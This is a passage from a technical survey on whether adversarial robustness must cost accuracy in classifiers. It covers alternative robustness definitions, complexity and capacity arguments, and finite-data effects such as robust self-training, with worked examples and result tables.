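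### Suggala and colleagues' argument

Suggala and colleagues start from the conflict between the proofs and the common belief that people are both accurate and robust. They measure robustness relative to a base classifier g, such as human vision. An altered input counts against a classifier only if g gives it the same label as before and the classifier initially agreed with g. They treat an initial disagreement as an ordinary mistake and do not count it again as an adversarial one.

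Their robust classifier minimises

standard error + λ · label-respecting error

where λ ≥ 0 sets the weight on robustness. They prove that, if g is Bayes-optimal, every minimiser is also Bayes-optimal for any λ. The proof is short. No classifier has a lower standard error than g. The label-respecting error of g is zero, because a successful attack on g would have to change its answer while leaving that answer the same. So g minimises both terms at once, and any classifier that matches its total must also have the lowest possible standard error.

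The theorem assumes unlimited data and a search over every possible classifier. Training programs usually minimise a smooth substitute for the error rate. For the logistic loss, a common substitute, the theorem also requires the more probable label's probability to exceed one half by some fixed margin. Suggala and colleagues defend the assumption that g is Bayes-optimal on the grounds that people often both supply the labels and judge the altered images. If people are not Bayes-optimal, a trade-off can return, because minimising the standard-error term pushes the classifier towards the most probable labels, while minimising the robustness term pushes it towards human answers. This could well happen on benchmarks where networks outscore people.

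The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, which excludes every attack that would change g's answer. It does not contradict the proof of Tsipras and colleagues, which is about a different quantity. Suggala and colleagues' results on the usual definition are more informative about real data. These results depend on a margin condition, which holds if the Bayes-optimal label almost never changes within ε of an input. Under this condition, minimising the standard error plus λ times the extra corrupted-instance error also gives a Bayes-optimal classifier, even when labels are random. If no Bayes-optimal classifier satisfies the condition, the minimisers stop being Bayes-optimal once λ is large enough.

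They checked this with points spread evenly over two squares of side 2, with a gap of 2 between them. In each square, the more common label had a probability of 70%, so no classifier could have a standard error below 30%. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 points had a standard error of 30% for every ℓ∞ radius up to 1, half the width of the gap. At larger radii, the standard error could rise above 30% when λ was large.

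Whether the definition matters for photographs therefore depends on whether they satisfy the margin condition. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies by Mahmood Sharif and others suggesting that CIFAR-10 violates it at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. They leave the question open for the radii researchers normally use. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) later reported that the classes in real image datasets are separated.

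Suggala and colleagues show why ordinary training often isn't enough for robustness, even when the Bayes-optimal classifier is already robust. One of their constructions has a few informative features and many that are pure noise. Suppose the informative features alone give 99.87% accuracy, with class means three standard deviations from the boundary. A linear classifier uses them correctly but also gives a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 to each of 10,000 noise features. Its accuracy is still 99.78%, but an attacker who changes every noise feature by 0.18 standard deviations can flip more than 99% of its answers without affecting the Bayes-optimal label. Unlike the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, these noise features carry no information, so removing them doesn't reduce accuracy. Ordinary training only weakly favors removing them, though, because the gain in accuracy is just 0.09 percentage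 points.

Ordinary training by gradient descent can also fail when several classifiers are Bayes-optimal. If the data occupy only some of the available dimensions, training never adjusts the weights on the others. Those weights keep their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit. In both cases, a robust and accurate classifier exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

### Letting the radius vary with the input

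The margin condition uses the same radius ε for every input. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) objects that a single radius can be too large where two classes nearly touch, which forces the classifier to mislabel some inputs. It can also be too small where the classes are far apart, which leaves the classifier less robust than it could be.

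Their alternative gives each input its own region of allowed changes. For an input x whose Bayes-optimal label is positive, the region contains every point closer to x than to any input that is negative or equally likely to have either label. The matching classifier, which they call the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes-optimal classifier, agrees with the Bayes-optimal one wherever data occur. Elsewhere, it gives the label of the nearest point that can occur in the data.

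In the earlier example of two separated groups, with negative points from 0 to 0.4 and positive ones from 0.6 to 1, this classifier has its boundary at 0.5. The region around 0.4 extends right to 0.5, which allows a change of 0.1, and the region around 0.1 extends right to 0.35, which allows 0.25. In general, an input can move in any direction by up to half its distance from the nearest input of the other class.

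Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that the classifier's accuracy under every change within these regions equals the Bayes-optimal standard accuracy. They also show that no classifier can keep this accuracy if the region around every input is strictly larger, although some regions can grow as long as others do not.

By this measure, robustness never reduces accuracy, but the guaranteed radius can be tiny. On the striped line, a point in the middle of a strip is ε/2 from the other label, so its guaranteed radius is ε/4. Near the edge of a strip, the radius shrinks to zero. The Bayes-optimal classifier keeps its perfect score only because the definition no longer requires it to withstand changes of size ε. Someone who needs protection against a specific attacker still faces the original trade-off.

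An advantage of this definition is that known methods can meet it without labels away from the data. The k-nearest-neighbours method labels an input by a majority vote among the k closest training examples. With n training examples, its standard accuracy approaches the best possible if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Robustness throughout the regions requires more, because the vote must be right everywhere in a region, not only at its centre. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that the method achieves this if k also grows faster than the logarithm of n. With slower growth, it fails on a simple distribution where x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the probability of a positive label is x. The guarantee holds only in the limit, and the definition does not specify how many examples are enough.

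Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, also argue for a locally adaptive measure. They compare standard Bayes-optimal classifiers with their robust counterparts and propose a robust loss of this kind. Its version for finite datasets gives a radius that depends on the training data, and they use this radius for data augmentation, adding altered copies of training examples. They prove that 1-nearest-neighbour classification stays consistent under this augmentation, meaning its error still approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows.

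A fixed radius can fail on the striped line because many copies of a negative point placed at distances up to ε fall in positive strips, where their negative label is wrong. More data only produce more mislabeled copies. Chowdhury and Urner's theorem assumes that each input has only one possible label, so it does not apply to the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues.

### Changing the training loss

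A network's output is a probability for each label, and Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, look for the source of the trade-off there. Let p(x) be the true label probabilities at x and q(x) the network's. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they match. Pang and colleagues write the usual adversarial training loss as

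average over x of max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ q(x′) )

Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 at one image and 0.7 at another image within ε of it. The loss at the first image pushes the network towards 0.9 at both, while the loss at the second pushes it towards 0.7. The loss therefore penalises a network that outputs the true probabilities, and training produces an overly smooth compromise. Pang and colleagues call it a paradox that the true probabilities are not optimal under a loss defined from them.

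Their self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, replaces p(x) with p(x′):

average over x of max over x′ of KL( p(x′) ‖ q(x′) )

SCORE is zero when the network outputs the true probabilities everywhere. "Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition" compares it with the usual loss on a one-dimensional problem with known probabilities, using 60,000 training examples. Only the network trained with SCORE matched the true probabilities, apart from a small gap that the paper attributes to the network's limited size.

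For real images, nobody knows p(x′). Searching for the worst x′ would also require knowing how p changes from pixel to pixel, and the researchers' estimates of this were too noisy to use. They got around the problem by replacing KL divergence with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality. For every x′,

D( p(x′), q(x′) ) ≤ D( p(x′), p(x) ) + D( p(x), q(x′) )

Taking the worst case and then the average shows that SCORE is at most the usual loss plus a constant C, which measures how much the true probabilities vary within the allowed changes. Reducing the usual loss therefore lowers an upper limit on SCORE. But a network with zero SCORE has a usual loss of C, so a network trained to a lower loss no longer matches the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional test with C of about 0.12, SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 training steps and then rose while the usual loss kept falling.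 Pang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why long adversarial training often makes results worse.

Training with plain distances worked poorly, so the image experiments used squared error, the sum of squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. They used it in TRADES, a form of adversarial training by Zhang and colleagues in which a weight β sets the penalty for changing the prediction under attack. The table compares KL divergence with squared error at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The wide networks were also trained on a million artificial images, and their KL figures come from earlier work by Rebuffi and others.

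| Dataset and network | Standard, KL | Standard, squared error | Robust, KL | Robust, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.47% | 83.50% | 49.14% | 49.44% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 85.97% | 88.61% | 60.73% | 61.04% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 86.94% | 89.01% | 63.58% | 63.35% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.46% | 65.56% | 33.49% | 33.05% |

Standard accuracy rose by two to five points with almost no change in robust accuracy. The new loss accounts for only part of that gain. The squared-error figures for the wide networks use β = 3. With β = 6, WRN-28-10 had 86.64% standard and 60.78% robust accuracy, so lowering β accounts for about two points of its 2.6-point gain. With β kept at 6, ResNet-18 gained two points in standard accuracy. In plain adversarial training of the same network, squared error lowered standard accuracy from 82.46% to 82.13% and raised robust accuracy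 from 48.39% to 49.41%. The best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, 89.01%, is still about six points below that of an ordinary wide network.

Pang and colleagues changed the training loss but not the test. For testing, they assume that the most probable label stays the same within 8/255 of each image, which makes corrupted-instance and error-region error identical. Under that assumption, the Bayes-optimal classifier also has the best possible robust accuracy, which rules out a population-level trade-off between the accuracies they measure. Their experiments support the narrower claim that part of the accuracy loss comes from a training objective that smooths probabilities too much. They acknowledge that an empirical trade-off remains and attribute it to limited training data.

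### Labels away from the data

The main practical objection to the error-region and label-respecting definitions is that they require the correct labels of altered inputs. A test set gives labels only for the original photographs, and there are far too many altered versions for people to check. Gourdeau and colleagues, who favour the error-region definition, call this an obvious disadvantage. Corrupted-instance error needs only the original label.

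They also show that missing labels can make robust learning impossible. Suppose the first two bits of every input are always equal, and the true label is either the first bit or the second. The learner can't tell which from any amount of data, and doesn't need to for standard accuracy. But an attacker who flips one of the two bits produces an input on which the two rules disagree. Any classifier the learner chooses has an error-region error of at least 50% under one of the rules. If the learner could ask for the label of any input, it could identify the correct rule with one query.

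Suggala and colleagues propose two ways to get the missing labels. A training program could query the base classifier directly, or it could use a substitute, such as a large network trained on related data. When the base classifier is a person, querying it about every altered image would be slow. If an attack also fools a substitute network, the program will treat the true label as changed and ignore the attack.

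Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining a quantity is separate from estimating it. Researchers can aim to measure error-region error and use corrupted-instance error as an approximation when the true label of an altered input is unavailable. The approximation is exact if small changes never alter the true label. But if that holds for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as Pang and colleagues assume, a better definition of error cannot explain why robust networks lose accuracy there.

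## Whether the trade-off comes from classifiers that are too simple

A trade-off can also arise when a robust and accurate classifier exists but lies outside the family of models that researchers train. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, built tasks with this property. Nakkiran assumed that robust image classifiers exist, because people seem to be robust, and asked why current methods don't find them. The cause could be too few examples, too little computing time or models that are too simple, and the tasks isolate the last of these.

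### Two tasks that defeat simple classifiers

In the first task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of n input numbers independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, and an attacker can change every number by up to ε = ½. The simple classifiers are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight, add the results and output the sign of the total.

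Suppose n = 40,000. The plain sum of the inputs averages 0.02 × 40,000 = 800 on the side of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 200. Its sign is therefore right 99.997% of the time. Random noise of up to ½ on every number only raises the standard deviation to about 208, but an attacker with the same limit can shift the sum by 20,000, which is enough to reverse practically every answer.

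Another classifier first rounds each number to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, and then adds. A change of ½ leaves each number nearer to its original value than to the opposite one, so rounding undoes the attack. This classifier is 99.997% accurate with or without an attack. Both classifiers are Bayes-optimal and give the same answers on unaltered data, so this task has no population trade-off.

Linear classifiers can't round. The table shows what happens when they add up only some of the inputs.

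| Inputs added | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 51.9% | 20.0% |
| 25 | 54.0% | 1.0% |
| 40,000 | 99.997% | about 0% |
| 40,000, rounded first | 99.997% | 99.997% |

For classifiers that give every input a weight of 0 or 1, Nakkiran proves that

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

where γ is a positive constant that depends on ε but not on n. If a classifier adds k inputs, it is wrong at least when all k point the wrong way, so its standard error is at least 0.49ᵏ. A standard bound on sums of independent numbers limits its robust accuracy to exp(−(ε − 0.02)²k/2). Eliminating k gives the inequality, with γ of about 0.16 for ε = ½. (The paper uses 0.01 where 0.51 − 0.49 gives 0.02, which changes only the constants.) The bound is loose, since at 1% standard error it still allows 48% robust accuracy. But it does force robust accuracy towards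 zero as standard error approaches zero. For arbitrary weights, the proof shows only that robust accuracy is at most 89% at this radius.

Robustness can require a much more complex classifier than a linear one with rounding added. In the second task, the input is a string z of n bits plus one extra number, and the label is g(z), where g is a function so irregular that predicting it noticeably better than guessing takes a number of steps exponential in n. The extra number is ε when the label is 1 and 0 when the label is 0. A classifier that reads this number has perfect standard accuracy, but an attacker can erase it. A robust classifier must therefore compute g from the bits, which is possible but takes exponential time. Nakkiran concedes that such functions are unlikely in nature and suggests using a function that is merely too hard for networks of a given size. An appendix to *Catastrophic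 overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) gives a milder example, in which no linear classifier can learn the task robustly but a polynomial of higher degree can.

### How large a robust network must be

Deep networks are far more flexible than linear classifiers, but they may still be too small. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved that the network size needed for robustness can be enormous even when the classes are well separated and a linear classifier is perfectly accurate. Their inputs lie on a grid with K positions along each of d − 1 axes. The last coordinate is slightly above or below ½ depending on the label, so a linear classifier can use it to separate the classes. A small attack erases that offset, and a robust classifier must then store the label of nearly every grid point, because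 the labels follow no pattern. Ten positions on each of ten axes give ten billion points. Robust error therefore stays above a fixed constant unless the number of parameters grows exponentially with d. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the required size grows exponentially with k instead, and Li and colleagues cite an estimate that k is about 10 for handwritten digits with 784 pixels. Being robust on only the N training examples takes about N·d parameters. They conjecture that limited capacity, more than faulty algorithms, explains low robust accuracy on test images. But the theorem concerns the worst labelling of the grid, and photographs probably have much more regular labels.

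*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) refined the result for training examples. It defines ρ as the attacker's ℓ2 radius divided by half the distance between the closest examples of different classes. With N training examples and d input dimensions, if ρ is below 1/(5N√d), robustness requires no more parameters than ordinary memorisation, apart from logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that limit is only about 7 × 10⁻⁸. For larger ρ, some datasets require a first layer with at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d) units. For data of CIFAR-10's size and dimension, that is a modest 768 units at ρ = ½. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) proves that about N·d extra parameters can make an accurate network robust on its training set, but robustness on new inputs can require exponentially many.

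Extra capacity also helps only if training uses it. The experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used artificial data with simple and complex features. At small perturbation radii, adversarially trained networks relied only on the simple features, and scrambling the complex ones had no effect on their accuracy. At larger radii, a fully robust classifier existed but needed both kinds of feature, and training instead produced networks with 50% standard and robust accuracy, no better than guessing.

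*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that reducing an image network's bias toward simple functions improved its resistance to PGD and three other gradient-based attacks. Under Pixle, an attack that uses output scores instead of gradients, a stronger bias could still help. Some of the improvement may therefore come from gradients that are less useful to an attacker rather than from real robustness.

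### Robust classifiers with no limit on complexity

Morris and colleagues remove every limit on the classifier. They allow any region of the input space to be the region where the answer is "positive". They then compare the Bayes-optimal region, A₀, with the region that gives the best robust accuracy, A_ε. Their measure is the Hausdorff distance. To calculate it, find the point of A₀ farthest from A_ε and the point of A_ε farthest from A₀, and take the larger of the two distances. For two thresholds on a line, this is simply the gap between them. Within any bounded part of the space, they prove that the distance is

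- at most C₀√ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary may have corners
- at most C₁ε if the boundary is smooth

The constants depend on the data, the norm and the dimension d, but not on ε. In the earlier Gaussian example with 20% positive inputs, the best robust threshold is 0.69/(1 − ε), which is about 0.69ε above the Bayes-optimal threshold when ε is small.

An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)). For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this is 0.999, so the bound barely shrinks even for such a small radius. The new exponents don't depend on d, but C₁ grows in proportion to it. For CIFAR-10, d·ε is about 96, while pixel values only run from 0 to 1. The new bound therefore isn't useful for CIFAR-10 unless the rest of the constant is below about 0.01.

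The theorem requires the data to be "non-degenerate". Inputs must occur with positive density everywhere, and the density of each class must change continuously. Near the boundary, the difference between the two densities must grow at least in proportion to distance from the boundary. These conditions make the Bayes-optimal boundary unique and rule out a gap between the classes. In the example of two separated groups, every cut between 0.4 and 0.6 is Bayes-optimal, so there is no single boundary to measure from. For such cases, Morris and colleagues cite work by Bungert and Stinson showing that, as ε shrinks, robust classifiers approach a Bayes-optimal one with the shortest possible boundary.

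The proof starts from the assumption that the positive region of the robust classifier, A_ε, extends a distance D into an area where negative labels are more common. Cutting a ball of radius r + ε out of that region protects all negative examples within r of the ball's centre, because an attacker can no longer push them into the positive region. The cut also exposes positive examples within r + 2ε of the centre. A ball of radius r + 2ε has ((r + 2ε)/r)ᵈ times the volume of a ball of radius r, or about 1 + 2dε/r times. Negative examples outnumber positive ones there by an amount proportional to D, so the cut reduces robust error if D is larger than some multiple of dε/r. But A_ε already has the lowest possible robust error, so D is at most that multiple of dε/r.

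The two rates come from different choices of the ball's radius r. If the boundary may have corners, the ball must fit between the farthest point and the Bayes-optimal boundary, so r is about D/2. Then D² is at most of order ε, so D is at most of order √ε. If the boundary is smooth, a ball of fixed size can be placed farther out so that it just covers the farthest point, and D is at most of order ε.

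A rough calculation suggests that √ε is the best possible rate for corners. For small ε, robust error is roughly standard error plus ε times the length of the boundary. Rounding a corner to depth r shortens the boundary by about r, which reduces the second term by about εr. It also mislabels an area of about r², where the class densities differ by about r, so standard error rises by about r³. The two changes balance when r is about √ε.

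Morris and colleagues contrast their 2026 theorem with earlier results for simple classifiers, and they misread the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers. The trade-off theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, and only their separate theorem on support vector machines is limited to linear ones. More complex models can remove the trade-off in Nakkiran's first task but not the one in the distribution Tsipras and colleagues use. The 2026 theorem doesn't contradict this, because the strong feature in that distribution takes only two values, so the data have no continuous density and don't meet the theorem's non-degeneracy condition.

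### From distance to accuracy

Two boundaries can be close together and still give very different standard accuracies. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) gives a formula for the accuracy lost by departing from the Bayes-optimal classifier. Choosing the less likely label at an input x lowers the chance of being right by |2P(x) − 1|, where P(x) is the probability that the label is positive. For example, if an input has a 60% chance of being positive, answering "negative" is right 40% of the time instead of 60%, a loss of 0.2. The total loss of standard accuracy is the average of this loss over all inputs, counting zero wherever the classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal one.

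If the boundary moves by a distance t, the loss in accuracy depends on the share of inputs it crosses and on how far their label probabilities are from 50%. If the density near the boundary is bounded, that share is roughly proportional to t. In non-degenerate data, the loss per crossed input is also at most proportional to t, so the total loss is of order t². This gives order ε² for smooth boundaries and at most order ε for boundaries with corners. In the Gaussian example, the loss is about 0.04 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 2.5 points at ε = 0.5.

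When inputs have many pixels, however, almost all of them can lie within a small distance of the boundary. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier could use only the average of the 10,000 weak features. Moving its threshold from 0 to 0.06 moves the boundary by only 0.06 in ℓ∞ norm, but nearly all positive inputs then fall below the threshold, and standard accuracy drops to about 50%. The theorem does not predict such a shift for these data, but the example shows that a bound on how far the boundary moves does little to guarantee accuracy when most inputs lie near the boundary.

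The theorem also does not guarantee high robust accuracy. In the Gaussian example at ε = 0.5, even the best robust classifier barely beats one that always answers "negative".

### How many examples the guarantee needs

Morris and colleagues also prove a version for n training examples. It requires both classes to have some minimum density throughout the region, so any input could have either label. The distance bounds then hold with high probability if n is at least of order ε^(−Cd), for a constant C above 3/2. This many are needed because every ball of a radius much smaller than ε must contain an example, and the number of such balls grows exponentially with the dimension.

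Morris and colleagues don't apply this condition to a real dataset. For CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072), with ε = 8/255 and C = 3/2, it gives about 10^6,900 examples, ignoring constants. That many would be enough for their guarantee, but nobody has proved that so many are necessary. Morris and colleagues attribute part of the requirement to their proof technique and expect about ε^(−d) examples to be enough for smooth boundaries, which would still be about 10^4,600 for CIFAR-10. Far fewer may be enough if images occupy only a small, low-dimensional part of the space, but the theorem assumes that the data fill all d dimensions.

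## Trade-offs that come from limited training data

A network large enough to represent an accurate and robust classifier may still fail to learn it, because many functions fit a limited training set equally well and training selects only one. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that this selection alone can reduce standard accuracy. In their setting, the true function is linear, so a linear model can represent it. The labels contain no noise, and no allowed perturbation changes the correct answer. The true function is therefore perfectly accurate and robust, yet adding correctly labelled perturbed examples to the training set can make predictions on unaltered inputs worse.

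### How correct examples can make an estimate worse

Their simplest case has three features. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of them, with true weights (2, 0, 2), and the training set has one example, the input (0, 0, 1) with outcome 2. This example fixes the third weight at 2 but gives no information about the other two.

In such cases, minimum-norm interpolation selects the weights with the smallest Euclidean length among all those that fit the training data exactly. Here, those weights are (0, 0, 2). Raghunathan and colleagues study this rule because large networks also fit their training data almost perfectly, so the training method determines which of the many solutions they reach.

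The training set now also includes a perturbed copy of the example, (1, 1, 0), which keeps its label because the true weights still give 2. Fitting the copy requires the first two weights to add up to 2, and the minimum-norm solution splits that sum equally, giving (1, 1, 2). This moves the first weight from 0 to 1, closer to its true value of 2, but it also moves the second weight from its correct value of 0 to 1. The new example determines only the sum of the two weights, and the minimum-norm rule divides that sum incorrectly.

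The effect on predictions depends on how much each feature varies. Let the features be uncorrelated with mean zero, and let the first two have variances 1 and 10. The average squared error on unaltered inputs is each variance times the squared error of its weight, added up:

one example: 1 × 2² + 10 × 0² = 4

with the perturbed copy: 1 × 1² + 10 × 1² = 11

Suppose an attacker can add or subtract the same change, (1, 1, −1), at any input. With the new weights, this change doesn't affect predictions, so the error stays at 11 under attack. With the old weights, it shifts every prediction by 2, which raises the error to about 14.4 if the first feature follows a normal distribution. Training on the perturbed example has improved robustness and worsened standard error, even though some model has zero error on both measures.

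Raghunathan and colleagues give the exact condition. If the first two true weights are a and b, with a positive sum, and their features have variances λ₁ and λ₂, the extra example raises the standard error when

λ₂(a − 3b) > λ₁(3a − b)

With b = 0, the second feature's variance must be more than three times the first's. Their general theorem divides what the original data left unknown into a part v that the added examples reveal and a part w that stays unknown. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, the standard error falls by

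vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example, v = (1, 1) and w = (1, −1), so the terms are 11 and −18 and the error rises by 7. When all features have the same variance and no correlation, the second term is zero and correct extra examples can't raise the error. The problem also disappears once the data determine every weight, so this is a finite-sample trade-off.

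*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, illustrates the problem with a staircase. The true function rounds its input down to a whole number, and most of the data lie at the front edge of each step, where a straight line fits them. The model is a smooth curve that bends as little as possible. Perturbed examples lie slightly further along each step at the same height, so they force the curve to flatten there. If the training set covers only the lowest five of ten steps and the perturbed examples fill a short stretch of each, the curve stays flat beyond the fifth and misses the top step by five, while the straight line is correct at the front edge of all ten. In simulations, robust training had higher test error than standard training with few samples, but the difference shrank as the training set grew and eventually reversed.

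### Robust self-training

The harm in these examples comes from a mismatch: the training rule prefers short weights or little bending, while the standard error depends on which inputs are common. Unlabelled inputs show which are common, and they are usually much cheaper to collect than labelled ones. Robust self-training, which three groups led by Yair Carmon, Amir Najafi and Jonathan Uesato proposed in 2019, uses them in two steps:

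1. Train a standard model on the labelled data and use it to label the unlabelled inputs.
2. Train a new model robustly on both sets, treating the standard model's answers as labels.

For the linear problem, Raghunathan and colleagues assume unlimited unlabelled inputs. Their version considers only weights that fit the labelled data and give the same prediction under every allowed change to an input. Among these, it chooses the weights whose predictions on typical inputs differ least from the standard model's. In the example, this means minimising 1 × a² + 10 × b² subject to a + b = 2. Most of the total of 2 goes to a, which corresponds to the feature that varies less.

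| Training | Weights | Error, unaltered | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | 14.4 |
| With the perturbed copy | (1, 1, 2) | 11 | 11 |
| Robust self-training | (1.82, 0.18, 2) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

"Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy" proves that in noiseless linear regression, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the standard model that supplied the labels, and that its robust error equals its standard error. The squared distance between two models here is the average squared difference between their predictions. The models that satisfy the constraints form a flat set that contains the true function, and robust self-training picks the model in that set nearest to the standard model. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the standard model to the truth equals the squared distance from the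 standard model to the chosen model plus the squared distance from the chosen model to the truth. In the example, 4 = 3.64 + 0.36. The guarantee therefore holds even when the standard model's labels are quite wrong.

Image classification satisfies none of these assumptions exactly, so the researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10. They added 500,000 unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, to the 50,000 labelled ones. All networks in the table are WRN-28-10, the ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, and robustness was measured with PGD attacks.

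| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adding unlabelled images to adversarial training raised standard accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7. The architecture was the same, so the network trained without those images had not reached a limit that would hold even with unlimited data. But some trade-off remained. Ordinary training reaches 96.4% standard accuracy when it also uses the unlabelled images, which is 4.6 points higher than adversarial training, compared with a gap of 7.9 points when neither uses them.

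At smaller radii, the results look closer to the theorem. With a smaller network (WRN-40-2) and a radius of 2/255, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 94.63% to 92.69%, while robust self-training raised it to 95.15%. Robust accuracy was 77.87% with adversarial training and 83.50% with robust self-training. Comparing 95.15% with 94.63% somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the network that scored 94.63% was not trained on the unlabelled images.

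The trade-off also depends on the kind of perturbation. For rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, training on the worst of ten random transformations gave 95.0% standard accuracy, slightly above the 94.6% from ordinary training. Robust self-training raised standard accuracy further, to 95.8%, and raised robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%. Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data could remove the trade-off.

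### Two experiments on the size of the training set

If limited data cause the loss, it should shrink as the training set grows. Two experiments measured this and seem to disagree.

Tsipras and colleagues compared the standard accuracy of ordinary and adversarial training on increasingly large samples of handwritten digits and of photographs from CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. They used ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks in separate runs. With few samples, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, mainly on the digits and much less on the photographs. As the samples grew, the benefit shrank, and adversarial training eventually lowered accuracy. The researchers explain the early benefit as data augmentation. A good digit classifier should ignore small pixel changes, they argue, and perturbed copies teach it to do so when there are too few digits to learn this from.

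Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training led to higher error on unaltered images than standard training, and that the gap narrowed as the training set grew. They used only CIFAR-10, with training sets of 1,250 to 50,000 images. They trained WRN-40-2 networks for 200 passes through each set, gave unaltered and perturbed images equal weight, and averaged two runs. They kept the perturbation radii small because this network could not fit perturbed images at 8/255.

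The two groups' results nearly agree on the full CIFAR-10 training set, so their conflict is about what happens with less data. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Raghunathan and colleagues' network by 1.9 points. Tsipras and colleagues also tried training on an equal mix of unaltered and perturbed images, which lowered their network's accuracy by 2.1 points at the same radius.

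Most of the disagreement goes away when the datasets are considered separately. In the linear example, if the true weights had been (1, 1, 2), the perturbed copy would have led to exactly the right answer. An added example helps when the training rule fills in the missing information correctly and hurts when it doesn't, so training on a small sample can produce either result. Handwritten digits may well be a favourable case. Tsipras and colleagues themselves suggest that ignoring small pixel changes matters less for classifying photographs.

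The two CIFAR-10 trends are harder to reconcile because the experiments differ in network, radius and training mix. Network capacity may partly explain the difference. Raghunathan and colleagues' networks fitted almost all their training images, both unaltered and perturbed. A network too small to do this would fit the images less well as the training set grew, and its gap could widen. Neither experiment isolates the effect of capacity or can show what happens with unlimited data. A gap that narrows to 1.9 points at 50,000 images might reach zero with more data or level off above it.

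### Separating the two trade-offs

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) calculates the unlimited-data limit and then adds the effect of a finite sample. It uses the noisy linear regression of Bahmani's example, with p independent normal features and an attacker who can shift each input by up to ε in ℓ2 norm. Even the true weights are vulnerable in this problem, unlike in the one studied by Raghunathan and colleagues.

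With unlimited data, the best compromises between accuracy and robustness are the true weights multiplied by a common factor below 1. In the paper's main example, signal and noise have the same variance and ε = 0.5. With the noise variance scaled to 1, the true weights have a squared error of 1.00 on unaltered inputs and 2.05 under attack. Shrinking them to about 52% of their size minimizes the error under attack, at 1.76, but raises the error on unaltered inputs to 1.23, an increase that more data cannot remove.

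Javanmard and colleagues then calculated how well adversarial training performs with n examples and p features, when both are large and their ratio is fixed. At any finite n/p, training falls short of the best possible trade-offs. They proved that this gap shrinks to zero as n/p grows, provided that the trainer chooses a suitable perturbation radius for each trade-off. Simulations with 1,000 features closely matched the calculated curves.

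The direction of the finite-data effect on standard error also depends on n/p. With fewer examples than weights, training at small or moderate radii reduced the standard error. At ten examples per weight the benefit had almost vanished, and larger radii increased the error. A formula in their proof suggests why. For a given set of weights, the worst allowed change turns each squared error into

(|error| + ε × length of the weights)²

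so adversarial training penalises long weights. With little data, this stops the model from fitting noise. With plenty of data, it mostly removes real signal. Javanmard and colleagues connect this pattern to the experiment of Tsipras and colleagues. It also fits the theorem of Raghunathan and colleagues, because all the features here have equal variance and no correlation, a case in which correct perturbed examples do no harm.

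More data can even make a robust model steadily less accurate. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied two Gaussian classes with means +μ and −μ in each feature, an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε, and a linear loss that rewards a large score on the correct side. Adversarial training has a simple solution in this setting. For each feature, the product of its value and the label is averaged over the training set. The feature gets its full allowed weight if this average is farther than ε from zero, and zero weight otherwise.

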